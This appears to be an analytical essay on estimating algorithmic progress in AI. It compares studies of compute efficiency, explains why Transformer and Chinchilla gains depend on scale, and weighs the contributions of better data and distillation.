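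Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the ideas that first made the target reachable. The 44-fold figure excludes AlexNet's own contribution because it measures progress since AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown thought such leaps might be worth a hundredfold or more, so they considered their estimate too low. They also found faster progress in translation, where the Transformer matched the 2014 sequence-to-sequence system three years later with 61 times less compute.

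*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives another reason to think the figure is too low. Someone who rebuilds an old network today unknowingly benefits from years of better software, so the network looks more efficient than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results and found that efficiency doubled about every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year.

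The best current example of a fixed target is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. All contestants use the same training text, and the organisers record every winning entry. Gundlach calculated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that efficiency at this size rose 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, about 30-fold in all. Nearly all of the time saved in the contest came from using fewer FLOP, and other software improvements added only about 10%.

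Gundlach had also co-written *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested known innovations by experiment. At a similar scale, about $10^{18}$ FLOP, those experiments imply a gain of 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. This matches the speedrun rate partly by luck, because from 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations, and that some contest tricks would not work in larger models. Including better training text and better use of it raises the speedrun total to roughly 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but he had to infer the contribution from text using patchy information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

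### Fitting a curve to hundreds of models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a scaling law with time in it:

$$\text{error} = \frac{a}{(N e^{nt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

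$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $t$ the year. The constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how error falls as $N$ and $D$ grow. The rates $n$ and $d$ describe how fast better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate $n + d$.

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to threefold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 literally,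 since their data contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. Their model also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed why this can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to the text and understates progress. If developers with better methods train on less text because they can lead the market without more, the fit overstates progress. Either is plausible, because developers choose the size of a run after seeing how good their methods are.

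Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates. He set true progress at 45% a year, and the fit returned 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other. He also found a hint that Ho and colleagues' fit overstates progress. Its $\beta$ is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the methods fixed. If the fit underestimates the effect of more training text, it attributes too much of the improvement to time, and by Whitfill's first estimate it overstates the growth rate about ninefold.

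The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so a threefold annual gain would shrink to $3^{1/9}$, or 1.13-fold. That looks too low, since the speedrun showed a 1.6-fold gain with the training text unchanged. Whitfill said the gap in $\beta$ could have many other causes, and Ho and colleagues attribute it to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill's general objection is much stronger than the ninefold figure. It applies to nearly every estimate based on models developers chose to train, and adding more such models won't remove it. He proposes experiments that vary compute or methods at random.

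### Capability scores and the cheapest model at each level

Predicting text is only a stand-in for what people want from a model, and it misses most of what post-training adds. Newer estimates therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one capability score $S$ for 179 models, and related the score to compute:

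$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The constant $k$ is what a model gains from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of its methods and data. Two models with the same score satisfy $k \ln C_1 + b_1 = k \ln C_2 + b_2$, so an improvement of $\Delta b$ cuts the compute needed by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. To find $k$ without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes within the same family. They used the first, second and third generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models:

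$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

That gives a sixfold gain a year, but the result is very sensitive to $k$, whose value was set using twelve models. Setting $k$ from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, and setting it from Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Estimating $k$ from all models at once gives about threefold, though this probably attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

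The remaining approach needs no formula. It fits a line through the models that reached a certain capability with less compute than any earlier model that did. As a check, Ho and colleagues tried this on ten overlapping bands of capability. The compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year across the bands, with a median of about tenfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) lists a larger exercise of this kind by the researcher Aaron Scher. His median estimate was 16-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. When he averaged across capability levels using his own weights, he got about 60-fold. That is the top of the range cited for the field in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

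Each trend line is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can change it a lot. One of Scher's levels showed a 30,000-fold annual gain. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold. It is much more likely that xAI used more compute than it needed to reach that performance.

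### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on images | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Prediction error of a small model, same text | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Prediction error | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6-fold (about 3 to 20 by method) |
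| Scher, 2023–2025 | Benchmark score, cheapest models | 16-fold median, 60-fold weighted |

The higher figures come from benchmarks and the lower ones from text prediction or image recognition. Part of the difference is real, because post-training can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and developers now choose training data with such tasks in mind. But some of it comes from compute that the FLOP count leaves out. Public figures for training compute mostly cover pre-training, so extra post-training compute looks like better methods. Reasoning models also use far more inference compute on each question, which raises their scores but is not counted in $C$.

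Benchmark targeting has the same effect. If developers train for the tests, as Sutskever suspected, the resulting score inflation is counted in $A$. Ho and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by scoring models separately on benchmarks that leading developers publicise and on ones they don't. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, compared with average progress of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant. Targeting therefore probably explains little of the gap between threefold and sixteenfold, though unpublicised benchmarks may still resemble ones that developers train for.

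The largest disagreement is over which kind of progress to measure. A trend line through the models that need the least compute for a given capability measures how fast the compute needed to repeat somebody else's achievement falls. Effective compute measures how much better methods help the leader do something new. Catching up is easier because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. Epoch AI's post points out that a developer whose largest run is $10^{25}$ FLOP can use a strong model's output to make an equally good model with less compute, but cannot reach a higher capability that way.

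The 16- to 60-fold figures are therefore useful for estimating how soon people with much less compute will be able to reach a dangerous capability, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the best models. Even for the first purpose, part of the fall in compute occurs because the first models to reach a capability used more than they needed, so later models would have needed less even without new ideas.

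Estimates also differ in which savings they count. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), considered nanochat, a small model that matches the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for the original seven years earlier, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggested a plausible division:

$$600 = 6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8$$

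The factors are cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the chips, and better data. Their values are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the rate of algorithmic progress clearly depends on how it is defined. On these numbers, learning algorithms alone improved 1.3-fold a year, and everything except hardware improved 1.9-fold a year.

Byrnes doubts the faster rates. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. His estimate is fairly close to Gundlach's measurement, and it is compatible with much faster progress on benchmarks if data and post-training account for the rest.

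In the February post, Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He said his guess might change from day to day. He also gave the best reason to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year their methods would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs look broadly alike. As evidence that methods have improved, he compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From that gap and how GPT models' scores rise with compute, he estimated a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

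For the best models, "several-fold a year" is a reasonable reading of the rate of algorithmic improvement. Tenfold a year is possible only if it includes gains from data and post-training, and it cannot describe the whole period since 2019.

Work from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published in June, uses threefold as a conservative figure and notes a newer estimate of sixfold. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. His main source tracks inference compute because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. It uses the falling price of open models that reach a set score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and implies 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.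 The other three estimates are based on training and lower the average. The result mixes two kinds of efficiency, so it shouldn't be used in $E = A \times C$ as though it described training runs. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, showed no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's.

### Dividing progress between ideas and compute

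Because $E$ is a product, its growth is a sum once everything is in logarithms. If methods improve by a factor $g_A$ a year and compute grows by a factor $g_C$, the share that comes from methods is

$$\frac{\ln g_A}{\ln g_A + \ln g_C}$$

Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year is a reasonable recent figure, and the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* numbers imply the same rate. Scores rose 0.55 units a year, and better methods explain 0.297 of that, which leaves 0.253 for compute. Each e-fold increase in compute adds 0.168 units, so compute grew by a factor of $e^{0.253/0.168}$, or about 4.5, a year.

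| Gain from methods per year | Share from methods | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 24% | 76% |
| 3-fold | 42% | 58% |
| 10-fold | 60% | 40% |

Methods would supply 32% at the low end of Ho's interval (2-fold) and 72% at the high end (50-fold). The growth rate of compute affects these shares less. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 1.5-fold cheaper hardware by 2.5-fold more spending to get 3.75-fold growth, which raises each share in the table by only two or three points. The share in the top row is probably too low for the frontier, because it combines a rate from very small models with the compute growth of very large ones.

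In this accounting, methods therefore contribute more than half of progress only if they improve faster than 4.5-fold a year, and the evidence on $A$ doesn't settle whether they do. The methods' share has probably grown since 2012 to 2018, the period Hernandez and Brown studied. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs to get a total gain of 7.5 million-fold, and the same formula attributes about 20% of that to methods. But their 25-fold figure came from image recognition and left out new capabilities, so some of the apparent increase in share comes from better measurement.

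The table divides the growth of effective compute between compute and algorithms. Dividing the fall in prediction error instead gives compute more credit from the same data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper did this with Shapley values, a game theory technique that shares out a joint result according to each factor's average contribution. Compute, together with the larger models and datasets it makes possible, accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in predictions, and algorithms accounted for 5% to 40%. From an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, compute accounted for about 93%. These percentages don't conflict with the table's because they divide a different quantity.

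Double counting can inflate the total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, and his description included ways to run models more efficiently on the hardware. In an example from Byrnes, a developer buys more chips, the links between them become congested, and the share of the chips' rated speed that it achieves falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the developer records a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an analyst also counts all the new chips at 60%, the same improvement enters both $A$ and $C$.

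The accounting treats $A$ and $C$ as independent, so it cannot show what would have happened with less compute or fewer ideas. Developers raised both together, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this makes them hard to separate. Some methods only help in large runs, and researchers need compute for experiments to find any methods at all. If chips had stopped improving and spending had stopped growing in 2014, part of the 22,000-fold gain from methods would not have happened either, so the 42% share for methods does not mean that 42% of progress would survive a freeze on compute. The 58% share for compute also does not measure what developers would have gained by scaling up the methods of 2014, since nobody has shown that those methods could have used a million times the compute.

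## Improvements that pay off only at large scale

The formula $E = A \times C$ assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and concluded that it does not hold for the most important improvements. They later lowered their estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Commentary from early 2026 and the paper's ICML conference listing use the older figure.

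### Small models gain little

Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the usual modern refinements. They replaced one refinement at a time with an older technique, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3.

| Refinement | Older technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
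| Normalising the numbers before each block of the network | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embedding | The original Transformer's position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside the network | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
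| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

The researchers who first proposed such techniques generally reported larger gains than later comparisons found.

The gains also overlap. Gains are usually assumed to multiply, so a twofold and a threefold improvement together would give sixfold. When Gundlach's team removed four refinements at once to approximate a 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss expected from multiplying the separate gains. For the whole step from the design that preceded the Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. The test therefore exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

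Adding published results for techniques the team did not test, such as mixture of experts, still leaves the total improvement below 100-fold for small models. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold from models of all sizes. Either that estimate was far too high or the improvements help much more in large runs.

### Why the gain grows with compute

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, preceded the Transformer. It reads a passage one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, all on eight V100 GPUs over three days. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would make some errors. They estimated this minimum error at 1.9, subtracted it from each model's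 error, and fitted a power law to the rest.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer made the curve clearly steeper, but four later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed its slope.

To see what a steeper slope does, let the old method's error be $a\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's $b\,C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than $\alpha$. The two reach the same error when

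$$b\,C_{\text{new}}^{-\beta} = a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for the new method's compute gives

$$C_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C_{\text{old}}^{\alpha/\beta}$$

and the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

With equal slopes the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. When $\beta$ is larger, the gain keeps rising with compute. Here $C_{\text{old}}$ is the compute of the old method. For a model that already uses the new method, the useful question is how much more compute the old one would have needed to match it, and the same algebra gives

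$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_{\text{new}}^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

These are the two ways of measuring that Ho distinguished, and with unequal slopes they give different numbers for the same $C$.

The fitted constants are $a = 39.7$ for the LSTM and $b = 86.2$ for the modern Transformer. A Transformer run of $10^{22}$ FLOP therefore has an error, above the 1.9 floor, of

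$$86.2 \times (10^{22})^{-0.093} \approx 0.775$$

For an LSTM to reach 0.775 it would need

$$C = \left(\frac{39.7}{0.775}\right)^{1/0.067} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is about 3,200 times as much. The same sum at other scales gives:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same error (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 15 |
| $10^{18}$ | $9 \times 10^{19}$ | 91 |
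| $10^{20}$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | 540 |
| $10^{22}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,200 |

Every hundredfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about six. The slopes differ only slightly, but both curves are so flat that a modest difference in error corresponds to a very large difference in compute. To calculate the compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer, we raise a ratio of errors to the power $1/0.067$, or about 15.

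### Two changes and most of the total

To estimate the gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of notable models, which they estimated at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2025, growing 4.2-fold a year. That implies about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in 2023, for which the formula gives a gain of about 3,400, close to their published 3,360. Their total is therefore how much more compute LSTMs would have needed to match the Transformers of 2023.

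They attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla rebalancing (the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text), and about 2.6-fold to everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, rebalancing for 16% and the rest for 12%.

The benefit of rebalancing model size and training data also depends on scale, but for a different reason from the Transformer's. In a 2020 scaling-law study, OpenAI advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models. Under that rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, which in this case means roughly tenfold each. The old rule does little harm in the range where OpenAI measured it, but the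 imbalance gets worse as runs grow. By the formula that Gundlach's team derived, correcting it gains almost nothing at $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 3.4-fold at $10^{22}$ and about sevenfold at $10^{23}$.

Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. This explains why such a simple correction took two years. Even a brilliant researcher limited to $10^{19}$ FLOP would have had almost nothing to find.

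### Progress depends on the baseline

Byrnes also gives an example of how a single improvement can look like steady progress. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, and by 2025 the switch saves ten times as much compute as it did at first because training runs have grown. Even if nobody changes the algorithm in between, an analyst who compares each year's models with LSTMs will record a tenfold improvement over seven years, or about 39% a year.

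Gundlach and colleagues did the same with their own estimates. They considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with the same methods but more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, these models improve by about 63% a year. (The exponents in the latest version imply closer to 75%, since $4.2^{0.39} \approx 1.75$.) Measured against dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, they do not improve at all, because the team assumed that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

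That assumption is doubtful. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two later studies of mixture of experts. One estimates a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute, so the measured rate of progress against dense Transformers would be above zero even without a new idea. The general point still holds for any yearly rate of algorithmic progress that uses models from before 2017 as its baseline. Such a rate includes the growing gain from one old change of method, so it can stay high even when current methods aren't improving.

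### Ideas and compute together

The same curves can roughly separate the effect of the idea from the effect of scaling. If developers had never found the Transformer and had scaled LSTMs to $10^{22}$ FLOP instead, their best model would have matched a Transformer trained with about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is close to what Vaswani's team used to train its big model on a single server in 2017.

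If instead developers had found the Transformer but never gone beyond $10^{18}$ FLOP, they would have had a 91-fold gain over LSTMs. Scaling up to $10^{22}$ FLOP multiplied that gain by another 36. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the 2023 gain was available at the smaller scale, and developers got the rest only by building bigger computers. Ideas and compute are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because most of the measured gain comes from one idea whose value in 2023 depended on how much compute developers had added since 2017.

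Studies that divide past progress between ideas and compute have trouble with methods that help more in larger runs. The extra benefit rises with compute, so a statistical model may credit it to compute. Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, scale alone explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while shared and proprietary techniques matter considerably more away from it. Thompson also co-wrote the paper on the origin of algorithmic progress, so its results and these are not fully independent.

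Forethought argues that larger experiments also make a scale-dependent method easier to find, because it beats a well-tuned rival by a wider margin. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would have noticed eventually. This fits Sutskever's 2023 guess that other people would soon have started the deep learning revolution without its pioneers. Forethought's argument fits less well with what he argued in 2025, since it suggests that researchers with larger experiments need less insight to spot the same idea.

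### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments used very little compute, at most about $10^{18}$ FLOP for the Transformer and less than $10^{17}$ for the LSTM. The 2023 figure therefore extends the LSTM's curve by more than eight orders of magnitude, to over $10^{25}$ FLOP. In the February post from Epoch AI, Ho called this extrapolation heroic and said he got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the project had been short of compute.

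Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the result is to the gap between the two exponents. When they widened and narrowed the gap by 25%, keeping the error they had measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also let the fitted error at small scales shift, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The Transformer and rebalancing supplied most of the gain in every case. The 3,360-fold estimate is therefore accurate to about a factor of ten, while the claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust.

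The main worry is that Gundlach's team may not have trained the LSTMs well. The 95% confidence interval on the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001 either way, but it covers only random error in the fit. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, while the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In one test, the team turned off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and the LSTM's error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute. Another improvement of that size would shrink the Transformer's advantage a great deal.

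The estimates for the two scale-dependent items also come from curves with different exponents. The rebalancing estimate uses the Chinchilla study's fit, whose exponent is 0.154, while the team's own Transformers gave 0.093. The team attributes the difference to the training text and how each study tokenized it, and the 0.093 figure agrees with another careful replication. But multiplying the two estimates to get a total assumes that they describe the same models.

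Evidence from other studies on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach's team cites a 2017 study that found no difference in slope between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 study that found little difference among several translation architectures, including a hybrid of the LSTM and the Transformer. But *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers in speech recognition. LSTMs did better at small sizes, and the trends suggested that Transformers would do better at large ones. This matches the predicted pattern, but the effect is weaker than in text. The exponents imply that a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.3, compared with six for text.

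The choice of LSTM matters too. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared dense Transformers with a modernised LSTM in 672 training runs, on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and with up to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The modernised LSTM reached a lower error than the Transformer for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. Several of the researchers, including Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the original LSTM, work at NXAI, which develops the modernised version. Most of the runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which a Transformer's comparisons between tokens require a lot of compute, while Gundlach's team used passages of 128 tokens.

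The 352-fold gain is still historically accurate, because nobody had the modernised LSTM in 2017. But their result suggests that the flat curve is specific to the old LSTM rather than common to all networks that read text in sequence. If so, the Transformer was one way to get a network that keeps improving with scale, and researchers might have found another.

The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and everything in post-training. The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold, and better data could account for some of the difference. According to Epoch AI's post, models had also become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods whose value rises with compute cannot explain that improvement.

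### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Tom Cunningham and colleagues discuss the finding in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which is more than such a long extrapolation can support. But the alternative they write down makes the problem easy to see. In their notation $C$ is a model's capability, $A$ is the quality of its algorithms and $T$ is its training compute. The usual model is $C = A \cdot T$, and their extreme version of scale dependence is

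$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Suppose $T$ is 100. Raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, whereas in the usual model it would rise to 100,000. If the developer then doubles $T$ to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because the larger run can use more of the existing ideas. With compute fixed, better research can never raise capability above $T^2$.

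Cunningham's team replies that developers may have ended up with methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers had little reason to look for methods they would never have enough compute to use, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that do more with small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists use the term directed technical change for the way people's inventions depend on the inputs they expect to have.

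The reply fits Chinchilla well, since a company that expects to train very large models has a reason to study how to size them. It fits the Transformer less well, because Vaswani's team wanted better translation and shorter training times, and ran its experiments on one server. The steeper curve seems to have been luck, and it accounts for most of the 3,360-fold gain.

The best evidence for the reply comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants have an incentive to find methods that help at a small scale. Gundlach found a 30-fold gain at that size from 2019 to 2026. The Transformer was already in use in 2019, so it cannot explain this gain, which is also far more than the 1.33-fold gain his team measured for four standard refinements. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold over the same years, and they attribute the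 fall to algorithmic progress.

People who aim at small runs therefore find large improvements, though at a slower rate than most estimates give for frontier models. The speedrun also involves few people compared with the staff of the leading developers, who have had no reason to make small runs their main target. Nobody knows how much faster improvements would come if they did.

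## Better data and reasoning training

In the formula $E = A \times C$, the methods term $A$ covers all progress that compute does not explain. Much of that progress may come from better training data, which a developer can get by having a good idea, by paying people or by running another model. Reasoning training, which has changed how developers build models since late 2024, is just as hard to classify as either ideas or compute. It began as an idea that needed little extra compute, but about a year later it could take more compute than pre-training.

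### The case for data

AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should treat data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms. He thinks few purely algorithmic changes of recent years have had a massive effect. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's much older Llama 2, whose architecture and training setup he considers practically identical. Qwen3 is vastly better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

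Developers improve their data in several ways, which draw on different resources. They filter web text, often with a small classifier that picks out useful pages. They create synthetic data by having a strong model write new text or problems. They distil, training a small model to imitate a larger one's output. They also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such work, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

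Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and that his case was "theoretically just vibes". His case also fits Sutskever's suspicion that training models for the tests raises their scores more than their usefulness. Millidge became slightly more cautious about how soon human-level AI will arrive, because a system with a real capacity to learn shouldn't need experts to cover every skill.

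Distillation shows how gains from data can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the student's compute gives a 33-fold gain, but training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Published figures normally cover only the student, so the teacher's compute is left out of $C$ and its effect is attributed to $A$. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation is also the main reason why the inference compute needed for a given quality falls about threefold a year, since small models improve as the large models they copy improve.

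Ho is not convinced that data can explain the fastest estimates of progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast rates. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critique of Byrnes, gives an example of a more than tenfold gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. Better filtering of ordinary web text could still account for part of that gain.

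### Separating data from model design

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The texts range from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far larger scrapes of the web.

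They trained models with combinations of these recipes and texts at five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. Prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a model needed to match an older one's score when it used a newer recipe or text. At the largest budget, better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

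If the gains from newer recipes and newer text multiplied, they would come to about 44-fold over six years, but the newest recipe on the newest text beat the oldest pair by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The gains therefore overlap a good deal in terms of compute, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

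Gundlach's estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun suggest the opposite split, with gains of about 30-fold from better training methods and 10-fold from better text and better use of it. Byrnes guessed 8-fold for data in his analysis of nanochat. The estimates for data are therefore close, although only Patel and Han's comes from a controlled experiment. The estimates for model design differ. Speedrun contestants tune everything for one small model, whereas several of Patel and Han's recipes came from developers building much larger ones.

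Patel and Han make the related point that much model research serves to make big runs possible, by preventing instability or saving memory. Such research doesn't help at $10^{19}$ FLOP. The value of data may also fall with scale, because a small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one can absorb poorer text. Strict filtering would also leave a large developer with so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. The choice of test probably favours data too, because UltraFineWeb's filter selects pages for their effect on model performance. The Pile, a more varied collection with patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these English-language questions.

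Developers rarely report gains from better data separately from other improvements. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on architecture, optimisation and data curation cut the compute needed to match Llama 4 Maverick by more than a factor of ten, but it does not give the contribution of each.

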